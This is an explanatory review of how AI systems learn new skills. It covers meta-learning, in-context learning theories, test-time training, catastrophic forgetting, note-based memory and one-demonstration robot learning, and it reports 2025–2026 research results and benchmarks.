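The gradient lists how the error would change with each weight, and α is the step size. The developers then test the adapted weights θ′ on other dates in the same format. An outer loop adds up these test errors over many formats and changes the starting weights to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β × (gradient, with respect to θ, of the total test error at θ′)

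Here β is a second step size. The inner loop's changes are temporary, and each format begins again from θ.

Ordinary pretraining measures the error before the fine-tuning step, while MAML measures it afterwards. Suppose one set of starting weights has an average error of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 after one step, and another starts at 3.0 but falls to 0.4. MAML would select the second set, even though ordinary pretraining would select the first.

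Finn and colleagues showed the difference with sine waves of varying height and position. A network trained on all the waves at once was given conflicting answers for the same input, and it could not then fit a new wave from five points. The MAML network could fit a new wave from that many points. Even when all five came from one half of the range, it could continue the wave into the other half, because it had learned that the curves repeat.

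The results on images depended heavily on the task. After training on 1,200 handwritten characters and their rotations, the network was given one example each of five unfamiliar characters and classified new drawings of them with 98.7% accuracy. When a network trained on photographs was given one example each of five unfamiliar categories, its accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for guessing.

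### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning needs no fine-tuning step. The user types the example and the new date, and the model continues the text. *When Context Sticks* (2026) explains that, after GPT-3, researchers came to see this as meta-learning that nobody had explicitly set up. Pretraining is the outer loop, since documents contain many lists, tables and translations in which earlier items help to predict later ones. The inner loop happens while the model reads the prompt.

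A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The weights determine how the heads do this, and they stay the same throughout. But the numbers at the end of "9 July 2026 becomes" depend on all the text before that point, including the example, so the same weights can produce a different answer.

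Researchers have identified some of the heads involved. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. At the second "becomes", such a head finds the first "becomes" and makes C, the letter that followed it, more likely. C is the wrong letter for July, but the copying still helps because it favours answers that begin with a capital letter. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found much the same in models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Induction heads mostly helped establish which answers were possible, while other heads did more to pick out the correct one.

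A more abstract account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, as in the number game. The model behaves as if it had a prior probability for each task and updated it with each example. Suppose the prior for "letter of the alphabet" is ten times the prior for "always C", which is ten times the prior for "fourth letter of the month's name". All three readings predict C14/25 with certainty, so the example doesn't change their relative odds. Ignoring other readings, their probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%. A second example, 9 July 2026 written as G09/26, would rule out the last two.

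Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, proved a version of this, which holds with probability 1 once the number of examples, N, is large enough:

error ≤ β × e^(−αN) + ε

Here α depends on how easily the examples separate the right task from the closest competing task, β covers fixed effects such as the prior, and ε is how much the real model differs from an ideal Bayesian one. The result assumes that the task occurred in pretraining, because otherwise its prior would be zero.

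The office's date format may well be such a task. Tong and colleagues argue that a model can still perform it by chaining tasks it does know: numbering the month, turning the number into a letter, copying the day and shortening the year. The errors add up, so if each of the four steps fails 5% of the time, the whole conversion could fail up to 20% of the time. Chaining explains how a model can do a new task using ones it already knows, much like the robot that recombines known movements. But Tong and colleagues assume that the model already has the right list of steps, and finding that list is most of the difficulty when there is only one example.

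Other theories hold that a model reading examples does something equivalent to gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in training. Take a tiny model that predicts y as w · x (each number in x times the matching weight, added up), with all its weights at zero. After one training step of size η on the examples, using squared error, its prediction for a new input x is

η × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

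This is a sum of the example answers yᵢ, each weighted by how closely its input xᵢ matches the new one. A simplified attention head can calculate exactly this sum, so a network can in principle imitate a training step without changing its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) similarly connects in-context learning to associative memory, in which one item (March) brings back another (C).

The theories are mostly compatible, because induction heads are parts of the network, Bayesian inference describes the answers the network should give, and gradient descent is one way it might calculate them. None of them establishes how a large model converts the date, and the gradient-descent result shows only that attention could calculate answers this way.

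### Changing the weights just before answering

Test-time training combines the two approaches by briefly fine-tuning the model on the examples in the prompt before it answers. If the office supplied three converted dates, a program could hide the answer to one and use the other two as examples. Hiding each answer in turn, and showing the other two examples in both orders, gives six practice problems. The program trains the model on these, usually changing only a small set of added weights. After the model answers the real question, the program normally discards the changes.

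With only one example, the program has no others to practise on. It can train on C14/25 itself or make up more examples, but if it has inferred the wrong rule, the new examples will repeat the mistake.

*Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) offers a rough comparison of the two approaches in a robot model called GEN-1.5. The model succeeded 59% of the time on ten simple tasks after one demonstration in its input, and 83% of the time after ten weight updates on five minutes of data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the training data was 25 to 100 times as long as a demonstration, which lasted only 3 to 12 seconds.

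### Do examples teach a task or only identify it?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that language models hardly learn from the answers in their examples. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, and gave them 16 examples of each task. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that "This movie is great" might be labeled "negative", performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and was still usually well above what the models achieved without examples.

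Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the review texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Apparently, the models used the examples to identify what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed, then relied on what they had already learned about reviews.

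This could not work for the date format, because random labels do little harm only when the task is familiar. If the example had been "14 March 2025 becomes K02/19", the model would have had no earlier knowledge of the format to rely on.

To separate the two abilities, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared three kinds of label on 16 sets of classification problems:

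| Labels | Example | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "great film" is positive | Prior knowledge and the pairing |
| Random | "great film" is positive or negative by chance | Only its knowledge of a familiar task |
| Abstract | "great film" is 1 | Only the pairing, since 1 has no fixed meaning |

Pan and colleagues use "task recognition" for the ability to do well with random labels and "task learning" for the ability to do well with abstract labels. Task recognition was present in the smallest models, with 350 million weights, and neither larger models nor more examples improved it much. Task learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The 2022 result had come mostly from models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which may be why the labels seemed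 to matter so little.

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels also suggest that models can use the labels in their examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" throughout the examples. Small models ignored the swap, while large ones could follow it even though it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that swapped labels usually made performance on the original task significantly worse, which would not happen if models ignored the labels.

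Recognition and learning also seem to be partly separate inside a model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition learned less well from examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers take some of the internal numbers a model computes while processing a prompt with examples and copy them into its processing of a prompt without any. The model can then often do the task, as if those numbers summarized the examples. For tasks with several steps, such as the date format task, the information was spread more widely.

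But learning that "positive" is now "1" is a modest achievement, because the model already knows what a positive review is. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. The date format similarly gives new names to months the model already knows.

A harder test is whether a model can use knowledge that is new to it. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 documents with 1,899 tasks. A document might contain the laws of a fictional country, the manual for an invented product or the rules of a new game. The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the documents, a model solved under 1%, so the tasks did depend on new information. The models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to discover a rule from data or work within a simulation instead of applying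 a written rule. Inferring a format from C14/25 is a far simpler task of this kind.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, an answer counts only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. If failures were independent, a model that met 92% of individual requirements would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Strict marking can still be appropriate, because missing one clause of a law can make the whole judgment wrong.

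Later attempts to improve the results have had limited success. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods, which did little better than putting the whole document in the prompt. The best result in *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) is 28.1%, from a method that made GPT-5.1 list requirements and then check and repair its answer. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and newer models may well do better. The scores show that models do learn from their input, but they learn a whole body of rules much less reliably than a new label.

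### What remains when the session ends

A skill can be stored in a model's current input, in something saved outside the model, or in its weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, point out that this choice determines how long it lasts:

| Where the date format is stored | After the session | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the input | Lost | The user must show it again |
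| In a saved note | Kept | The system must find the note and apply it correctly |
| In temporary weights (test-time training) | Normally discarded | Training takes time |
| In permanent weights (fine-tuning) | Kept at first | Later training can overwrite it |

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning "suffers from long-term memory loss". The model that converted the July date correctly on Monday has no information about the format on Tuesday unless its input includes the example again.

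### Why new training can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. It can happen in a network with only two weights, u and w. Suppose the network's error is (w − 1)² on its old skill, writing ordinary dates, and (u + w − 3)² on writing dates in a new format. The network starts with u = 0 and w = 1, so its error on the old skill is zero.

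If the network now trains only on the new format, each step changes u and w equally, because both have the same effect on the error. Training ends at u = 1 and w = 2. The new format's error is zero, but the old skill's error has risen from 0 to 1. With u = 2 and w = 1, the network could have learned the new format and kept the old skill, but it missed this solution because training no longer included the old skill's error.

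*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sorts the remedies into three groups. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training, which brings (w − 1)² back into the calculation. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to old skills, in this case w. Architectural methods give new tasks their own weights, so w stays fixed and only u changes. In this small network, all three lead to u = 2 and w = 1. But in a large model, each weight may serve thousands of skills, and developers may not have the original training data or know which weights matter.

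Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training to find where forgetting occurs. It was concentrated in the weights that produce the scores for words the new text rarely used. Each training step raises the score of the word that came next and slightly lowers the others, so the score of a word that never appears can keep falling. A small change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without making them worse at the new material. Trying to repair the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5%.

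In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) deal with the shortage of old data by having the model write additional test questions and record its answers before training. Their method then shrinks weight changes that conflict with those answers. It reduced forgetting more than the existing methods they tried, and it worked better in the larger models within one family.

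These methods reduce forgetting during one further round of training. Continual learning requires a model to add one skill after another without losing the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues tested a simple version by training a model with four billion weights on 20 invented facts, one at a time, then asking about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. When it learned from a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt, it answered 13% to 31% correctly, depending on the method.

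Retention depended most on how the model was trained on later facts. In a separate experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. It then answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly if the ten came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. A model's memory of the office's format would therefore depend less on how carefully someone had taught it than on how the model was trained afterward.

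Some of the forgetting may be a failure to use information that is still in the weights. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but the statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained during training. The models were small and most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, so larger models learning ordinary facts might forget less. But a person learns far more than 20 sentences in a week at a new job.

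### Learning through notes

Saved notes avoid overwriting altogether. A harness can store "months are letters, A to L" in a file and add it to the model's input next time. To avoid overwriting, *DYNA* (2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores information in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt. That figure was graded more leniently than the 46%, but for models trained on varied examples, the difference in grading usually changed scores by only a few points.

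Notes work well for a date format, which fits on one line. They are harder to write for skills that build up over many attempts. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures how much systems gain from earlier tasks in a sequence, for example by finding an opponent's weaknesses over 120 poker problems. In these scores 0 is a baseline without memory and 1 is a reference ceiling:

| Model | Learning directly in context | Using a notepad |
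|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.196 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.076 | 0.003 |

Two of the three models did worse with the notepad, probably because a summary leaves out details that turn out to matter. The best of the twelve systems tested closed only about a fifth of the gap to the ceiling. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little sign of learning when models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that takes a person two to four hours per session. The models could keep notes between games. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's best score after ten games with its best score when given only two.

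The gains from the extra practice were about zero or negative in July but had improved somewhat by October. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 of the game's 21 objectives in one setting, while other leading models gained 2 or 3. But better play does not necessarily mean better learning. GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best human player had also used the card.

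An outside audit found that models' notes were often contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors thought the test might underestimate what models could learn with better support. Epoch AI accepted the point but declined to make the models reorganise their notes, because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

### Must a general learner keep changing its weights?

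Long inputs and saved notes have advantages over changing the weights. People can read, correct and delete a note, and thousands of copies of a model can share it. A company that lets each copy change its own weights would have to test every copy separately. If models keep getting better at writing and using notes, these methods may be enough for many jobs.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks learning without changing a model's weights won't be enough for intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's August 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he dismissed the idea that today's assistants learn continually: "Their weights never change." He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

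Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, training set or simulation, partly because it contains many other agents. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the most useful ones depend on where it is and what it is doing. Nobody can prepare a robot in advance for the exact wear in its motors, or an assistant for what its user is thinking today, so both have to keep learning.

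This is a good argument for continued learning, but it does not show that the learning has to be in the weights. A note that "the left motor pulls to one side" is also an approximation the robot learned from experience. Sutton's conclusion follows only if notes and long inputs cannot hold what a system learns from experience. That is plausible for skills that people struggle to put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle, and for new concepts that take thousands of cases to form, but much less plausible for office procedures.

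Sutton also objects to how language models learn. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another. In his view, they therefore have nothing to check their knowledge against, and unexpected events do not change them. Patel replied that models do adjust in context, for example by trying another approach to a maths problem when they notice that the first is failing. Developers can also give them goals through reinforcement learning, as they have for mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a system can calculate the consequences, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

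If the model first wrote Y09/26 and the office rejected it, the model could switch to G09/26 and keep using letters of the alphabet for the rest of the session. By most ordinary standards, it has learned from a surprise. Sutton's objection is stronger over longer periods, because the correction doesn't change the weights and the model starts the next session with the same wrong guess unless someone saved a note.

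Patel asked more broadly why an agent could not start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle prevents this, but said in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who rely on methods that improve with more computation. This is a generalisation from the history of the field, not a technical reason why a pretrained model could not keep learning.

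Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's alternative, a design in which every component learns all the time. Each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns, so some weights can change quickly while others stay nearly fixed. The system also keeps creating new abstractions from its experience. Individual step sizes could in principle reduce forgetting, much as fixing w did in the two-weight network, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The results for language models so far don't support this, since a model that loses half of 20 short facts is not yet ready to learn a job by changing its weights.

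## Can robots learn a task from one demonstration?

By late 2026 several robots could do simple tasks after a single demonstration, though two of the leading general systems still failed about four attempts in ten. Researchers had worked towards this for decades. Early industrial robots could repeat a movement that a person had guided them through, but they missed if someone moved the part. In 1994 Yasuo Kuniyoshi and colleagues proposed that a robot should instead watch a person once and work out the task from what it saw. In 2017 Yan Duan and colleagues trained a network that takes a demonstration as an extra input, while Chelsea Finn and colleagues applied meta-learning to the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *HOST* that such methods struggled to go beyond their training in a later, harder evaluation with completely unseen tasks.

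### Training a robot to follow demonstrations

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. To build one that can follow demonstrations, developers record each of many tasks several times. They give a neural network one recording as the demonstration and train it to reproduce the movements in another recording of the same task, where the objects are in different places. Copying the demonstration exactly would produce the wrong movements, so the network has to learn what the two recordings have in common. When someone later shows the robot a new task, the network's weights stay fixed, as in any in-context learning.

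In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) tested when robots can learn a task from one demonstration. They trained a simulated robot on 2,000 computer-generated drawings, with five demonstrations of each. People then drew 50 new figures, and the robot had to copy each one onto a board at a different angle. Its error was 81% lower than that of a policy that saw only the finished drawing. For a fixed number of demonstrations, training on more drawings with fewer demonstrations of each worked better, and the error kept falling until the training set had about 1,000 drawings.

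Demonstrations worked less well than verbal instructions when the training tasks had very little variety. The same researchers trained a real two-armed robot on three ways of folding a sweater. It succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts when told in words which fold to make, but in only 59 of 75 when shown a demonstration. In 12 of those 16 failures, it competently made some or all of a different fold. Choosing between three folds takes less than two bits of information, and a short phrase can supply that without irrelevant detail. A demonstration also includes the speed of the movement and the exact position of the sweater, and three tasks were too few for the network to learn that these don't matter.

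The researchers also looked at which part of the demonstration the network was using at each moment. In the drawing task, the network moved steadily through the demonstration as the robot drew. When the researchers erased part of a drawing midway, the network went back to the matching point and continued from there. So the network used the demonstration as a series of small goals, not just to identify the task.

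### Moving a recorded motion to a new place

Geometric methods need much less training. They record where the gripper was in relation to an object, then move the whole path along with the object. Suppose the demonstrator grasped a mug by its handle, 4 cm to the right of the mug's centre. The mug is now somewhere else on the table and has turned a quarter turn anticlockwise. Seen from above, the handle is now 4 cm beyond the centre instead of to its right, so the gripper should go there. The general rule is

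new gripper position = new mug position + R × (old gripper position − old mug position)

where R is the rotation from the mug's old orientation to its new one. The program applies the rule to every point on the recorded path and turns the gripper by the same amount. It mainly needs a reliable way to find the mug and its orientation in a camera image. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 system, MT3, that handled over a thousand tasks in roughly this way, with as few as one demonstration of each. It assumes that the robot holds each object exactly as the demonstrator did.

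Li and Brock (2026) point out in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* that replaying a path learned on one latch or door handle rarely works on another of a different shape, and that a small slip can make the attempt fail. Their robot instead records which physical constraints guided the motion. A demonstration of opening a drawer becomes a short plan: move to the handle, grasp it, pull in whatever direction the drawer allows, and stop when the drawer stops. The robot finds the exact direction and distance by feel each time.

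One demonstration often doesn't reveal these constraints, because people who know a task well touch things no more than they have to. The robot therefore repeats the motion with small exploratory movements to find out what gives way. If it still fails on a variation, a person takes hold of the arm and corrects it. The robot succeeded in over 90% of attempts on seven kinds of task, including opening locks with keys and operating a coffee machine. That is an excellent result for work that involves so much contact, but besides the demonstration, the robot relied on its own exploration, the human corrections, and four types of constraint that Li and Brock had chosen in advance.

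### Practising after the demonstration

In *ReGIL*, Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm one demonstration of each task and less than an hour to practice it. A person who has watched someone tie a knot usually needs a few tries too.

At each moment, the ReGIL program searches the demonstration for the stretch that best matches the robot's last few camera images. Early in training, it copies the demonstrator's action from that point and saves every attempt that succeeds. The robot then tries its own actions and improves by reinforcement learning. Its reward is higher when its recent images match the demonstration more closely, so it gets feedback at every step and nobody has to write a scoring rule for the task. Training also keeps the robot's actions close to those in the saved successes, but this constraint weakens over time, so the robot can eventually do better than the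 demonstrator.

The researchers tested three real tasks: reaching a target, inserting an object and opening something. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Target in the same place as in the demonstration | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstration | 63% | 40% |
| Imitation and practice, without searching the demonstration | 62% | 45% |
| Imitating the demonstration and the saved successes | 97% | 68% |
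| ReGIL in full | 97% | 80% |

Most of the improvement came from attempts in which the robot copied matching parts of the demonstration. Reinforcement learning added 12 percentage points when the target moved, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Practice without the search hardly helped, because a robot that tries things at random rarely succeeds enough times in an hour to learn much.

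ReGIL started with a ready-made vision model but no general training in handling objects, so it depended much less on earlier robot data than the large systems do. But it needed many attempts at each task, and the skill it learned was narrow, so another task requires another demonstration and more practice.

### HOST

HOST, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, learns a task from an ordinary video of a person, without practising. The main difficulty is that people and robots work at different speeds. For example, a person might open a drawer in the first 2 seconds of a 10-second video, while a robot takes the first 15 seconds of a 30-second attempt to do the same. A third of the way through each, the person is already reaching for the tape but the robot is still pulling at the drawer. If training pairs these moments, the network learns that the video is a poor guide to what the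 robot should do next.

Chen and colleagues therefore first trained a separate network to match recordings by progress through the task. It turns each frame into a list of numbers, then finds the best match between the frames of two recordings while keeping them in order. Measured against points that people had marked by hand, matching by progress was off by 0.6% of the task on average, compared with 7.9% for matching by clock time. They used these matches to prepare HOST's training examples. For each moment in a robot recording, the correct answer is what the robot did during the stretch that matches the next part of the video.

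After training, HOST repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how far the robot has got in the video.
2. It predicts what the robot's own cameras will show as the robot does the next part.
3. It works out the movements that would produce those views.

The robot makes 32 small movements, then repeats the cycle. Predicting its own views lets the robot replace the problem of imitating a human hand with the more familiar one of moving its grippers from one position to another. When Chen and colleagues removed the first two steps and had the network go straight from video to movement, success fell from 62% to 34%. When they kept those steps but gave the network the whole video at once, without matching by progress, success fell to 21%.

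They tested HOST on 50 new tasks, with 20 trials of each and the objects in different positions every time, and it had some success on all of them. They then compared it with other methods on a subset of these tasks:

| Method | What it received for each new task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that follows typed instructions | An instruction | 17% |
| Best earlier method for learning from one video | One human video | 19% |
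| Best fine-tuned policy (Wall-OSS) | 50 demonstrations on the robot itself | 56% |
| HOST | One human video | 62% |

The lead over fine-tuning is about one extra success in every 20 trials, so it is safer to say that one video did about as well as 50 demonstrations. That is still remarkable, because recording the 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning on them took at least four hours per task, while HOST was ready about 29 seconds after the person began. The large lead over the earlier one-video method is also good evidence that the technique matters, because Chen and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods on the same network and trained them on the same data.

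HOST kept its old skills because learning a new one didn't change its weights. On seven tasks from its training set, it did as well after learning a new task as before, apart from normal variation between trials. The three fine-tuned policies kept only 20%, 22% and 43% of their original performance, though methods designed to reduce forgetting would probably have kept more than the ordinary fine-tuning used here. HOST saves its videos and finds the right one by comparing the instruction and the scene with its stored examples. Chen and colleagues expect this search to become less reliable as the collection grows and contains tasks that look nearly alike.

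The 29 seconds exclude the training HOST needed beforehand. HOST first learned to follow demonstrations from 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks, an average of about 845 per task. It then trained on 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. Its network began as Wan2.2, a five-billion-weight video generator that already contained a good deal of information about how scenes change. When Chen and colleagues left out the first stage of robot training, HOST performed poorly, and its success rose steadily as they put more of the recordings back.

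Divided among the 50 new tasks alone, the training recordings come to nearly 4,000 per task. If the same system could learn 10,000 more tasks, that figure would fall to about 20. The comparison between methods is still fair, because the policies compared with HOST had trained on the same robot recordings, and two of them on other large collections as well. But the results do not mean that a robot needs only one example to learn to handle objects.

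### GEN-1.5 and S1

*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published by the robotics company Generalist AI in August 2026, describes a model that had not been trained to follow demonstrations. The company had trained it for more than eight months to predict movements in recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses, factories and other places. The model's input holds the last 30 seconds of video, other sensor readings and movements. When engineers inserted a demonstration lasting a few seconds into this input, as if it had just happened, the robot did the task.

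GEN-1.5 averaged a 59% success rate after one demonstration and 83% after brief fine-tuning on about 50, across ten short tasks such as undoing a zip, opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. Most of the demonstrations were easier to imitate than HOST's videos, because a person recorded them with handheld grippers that captured movements as well as images. In some cases the robot could also copy someone who used their bare hands in front of its cameras.

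Generalist AI isn't sure where the ability came from. One of its suggestions is that the model learned it from the repetition in physical work. Someone who packs boxes repeats the same cycle, so a model that has seen one cycle can predict the next more accurately by copying the pattern. This resembles the usual explanation for in-context learning in language models. The suggestion is plausible, but the company hasn't tested it, for example by removing repetitive work from the training data.

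GEN-1.5 could also combine demonstrations. Engineers gave it one recording of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and another of someone taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks, one after the other, and added the movements in between, which neither recording contained.

The 30-second memory limits GEN-1.5 to short demonstrations. Skild AI, a rival company, reported much longer tasks in the same month. In its *Introducing S1*, robots potted a plant, cooked pancakes, made filter coffee and assembled a kit, each after one video of a person doing the task. Some of these tasks took up to ten minutes. The robot started potting 11 minutes after staff began recording the demonstration.

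Unlike GEN-1.5, S1 was trained specifically to follow demonstrations. Skild AI also trained two versions of a model on the same data, one given a demonstration of each task and the other a typed instruction. With 1,000 hours of data, the instructed version did better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%. With 100,000 hours, the version given demonstrations was ahead, and it led by 66% to 9% on unfamiliar tasks. This fits the sweater experiment, since demonstrations became useful only after enough varied training. The instructed version needed about 380 extra demonstrations of a new task to catch up, and reached 86% with 2,000.

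S1's 66% is the success rate for individual steps, and people stepped in after a failure so that the robot could attempt the rest of the task. If failures were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete ten steps without a failure less than 2% of the time. S1 often tries again after a mistake, so its chance of finishing would be higher. The videos show that it can complete long tasks, but the 66% doesn't measure how often it does so without help. It also isn't comparable with HOST's 62% or GEN-1.5's 59%, which are success rates for whole tasks.

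### When a demonstration doesn't help

Large language models can now control robots directly, although they weren't built for this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. The model looked at camera images and chose each position for the grippers, and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. It succeeded 22.5% of the time across 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard.

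Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on 340 layouts from 34 tasks, with and without one demonstration from a different layout of the same task. They supplied the demonstration either as images with gripper positions or as a written description of the movements. Overall, Astra succeeded less often with a demonstration than without one.

This is a reason not to assume that a capable model will benefit from any example, but a demonstration had little to add in this experiment. Astra's instructions already included a written description of the task and the stages that earned points, so it often had the right plan but carried it out badly. It lifted an object to the wrong height, approached from the wrong angle or corrected itself too late. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging digits to make the largest number, a task on which no specialised policy reached 5%. It never managed to insert tubes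 into a rack, which the best specialised policy did 59% of the time. Seeing the right movement once, with the objects in different positions, does not make a model's own movements more precise.

A demonstration did help when a language model could leave the delicate movements to a specialised policy. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Astra plan simulated tasks and call on a trained policy to grasp things. They cut one demonstration per task into labelled clips, such as "grasp 1" and "release 1", which Astra could look up as it worked. Success across the whole set rose from 92.6% to 96.5%. On the longest tasks, the form of the demonstration mattered a great deal:

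| What Astra received | Success with changed instructions | Success with objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 85% | 72% |
| A few still images | 86% | 74% |
| The whole video | 84% | 66% |
| Clips to look up when needed | 90% | 84% |

In one case, the robot gripped a coffee pot by the top and failed to lift it. Astra opened the clip of that step in the demonstration, saw that the demonstrator had held the pot by its handle, and tried again that way. The whole video contained the same information but, if anything, made the results worse, probably because the relevant second or two was hard to find. In attempts that still failed, Astra looked at about 21 clips on average, compared with 4 in successful ones. It kept watching a step that the robot could not physically carry out.

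The margins are small, and each clip-based result in the table comes from 50 attempts. The specialised policy had also trained on the standard versions of these tasks, so the experiment shows that a demonstration can help a robot adapt a familiar task but provides little evidence about learning a new one.

Language models are also getting better at controlling robots without any demonstration. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on a real two-armed robot, allowing 40 actions per attempt and giving partial credit for each stage of six tasks. The best models averaged 45% to 48% of the available credit, and the record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The score can double only once more before it reaches 100%, but the result on demonstrations could soon be out of date, because a model that controls the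 robot more precisely might make better use of a demonstration.

Even the best models usually failed where the physical situation was awkward. In one task, the robot had to stand up bottles that lay near the limit of its reach. It stood one bottle upright in six of 180 attempts and never managed two. In another task, a model squeezed the curved cap of a pen and shot it across the table.

### How new were the "new" tasks?

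A robot that succeeds after one demonstration may have recognised a task it already knew, combined familiar movements in a new order, or acquired a movement it couldn't make before. The 2026 results rule out simple recognition in several cases. In their survey of in-context learning for robots, Huang and colleagues propose a first test in which researchers change only the demonstration and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. GEN-1.5 passed this test with the pencil pouch, unzipping it or taking money from it depending on the recording. Passing shows only that the robot used the demonstration, because a robot that already knew both tasks would also pass.

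Policies that relied on typed instructions instead of a demonstration completed only 9% of steps in Skild AI's test and 17% of tasks in HOST's, so the demonstration clearly supplied information that the instructions did not.

However, that information may have been which existing movement to use, rather than how to make a new one. A model that has not encountered the phrase "press the filter into the funnel" may fail to connect it with a pressing movement it can already make. Once it sees someone press the filter, it can use that movement.

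The evidence that one demonstration helps robots with new combinations of familiar actions is strong, because some researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. Patel and colleagues generated hundreds of simulated tabletop tasks and held some out. In one held-out set, the robot had picked up bowls from every starting place and put them in every destination during training, but not in the pairings used in the test. One demonstration raised success on these tasks by 13 percentage points over a typed instruction. The advantage was 21 points in a harder set, further from the training data, where the robot had to do two familiar tasks in a sequence it had never done before.

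A well-known example comes from π0.7, a 2026 model by Physical Intelligence, the company behind one of the policies that HOST competed with. The model's training data contained hardly any recordings of air fryers, but a robot running it could use one when a person talked it through the steps. Opening, inserting and closing were familiar movements, and the person supplied the plan. This is good evidence that robot models can recombine what they have learned, but the robot relied on spoken coaching, not a demonstration.

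It is harder to show that a robot has learned a new movement. Generalist AI says it did not engineer its ten test tasks into the training data, but the data may still have contained similar tasks. The company searched nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes for another purpose, and it would be surprising if none of them showed anyone handling ordinary household objects such as zips, jars and wallets. The company itself describes the quickest kind of adaptation as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". It found that ten weight updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. This fits the description but doesn't prove it, because a small change spread over a large network can have a considerable effect.

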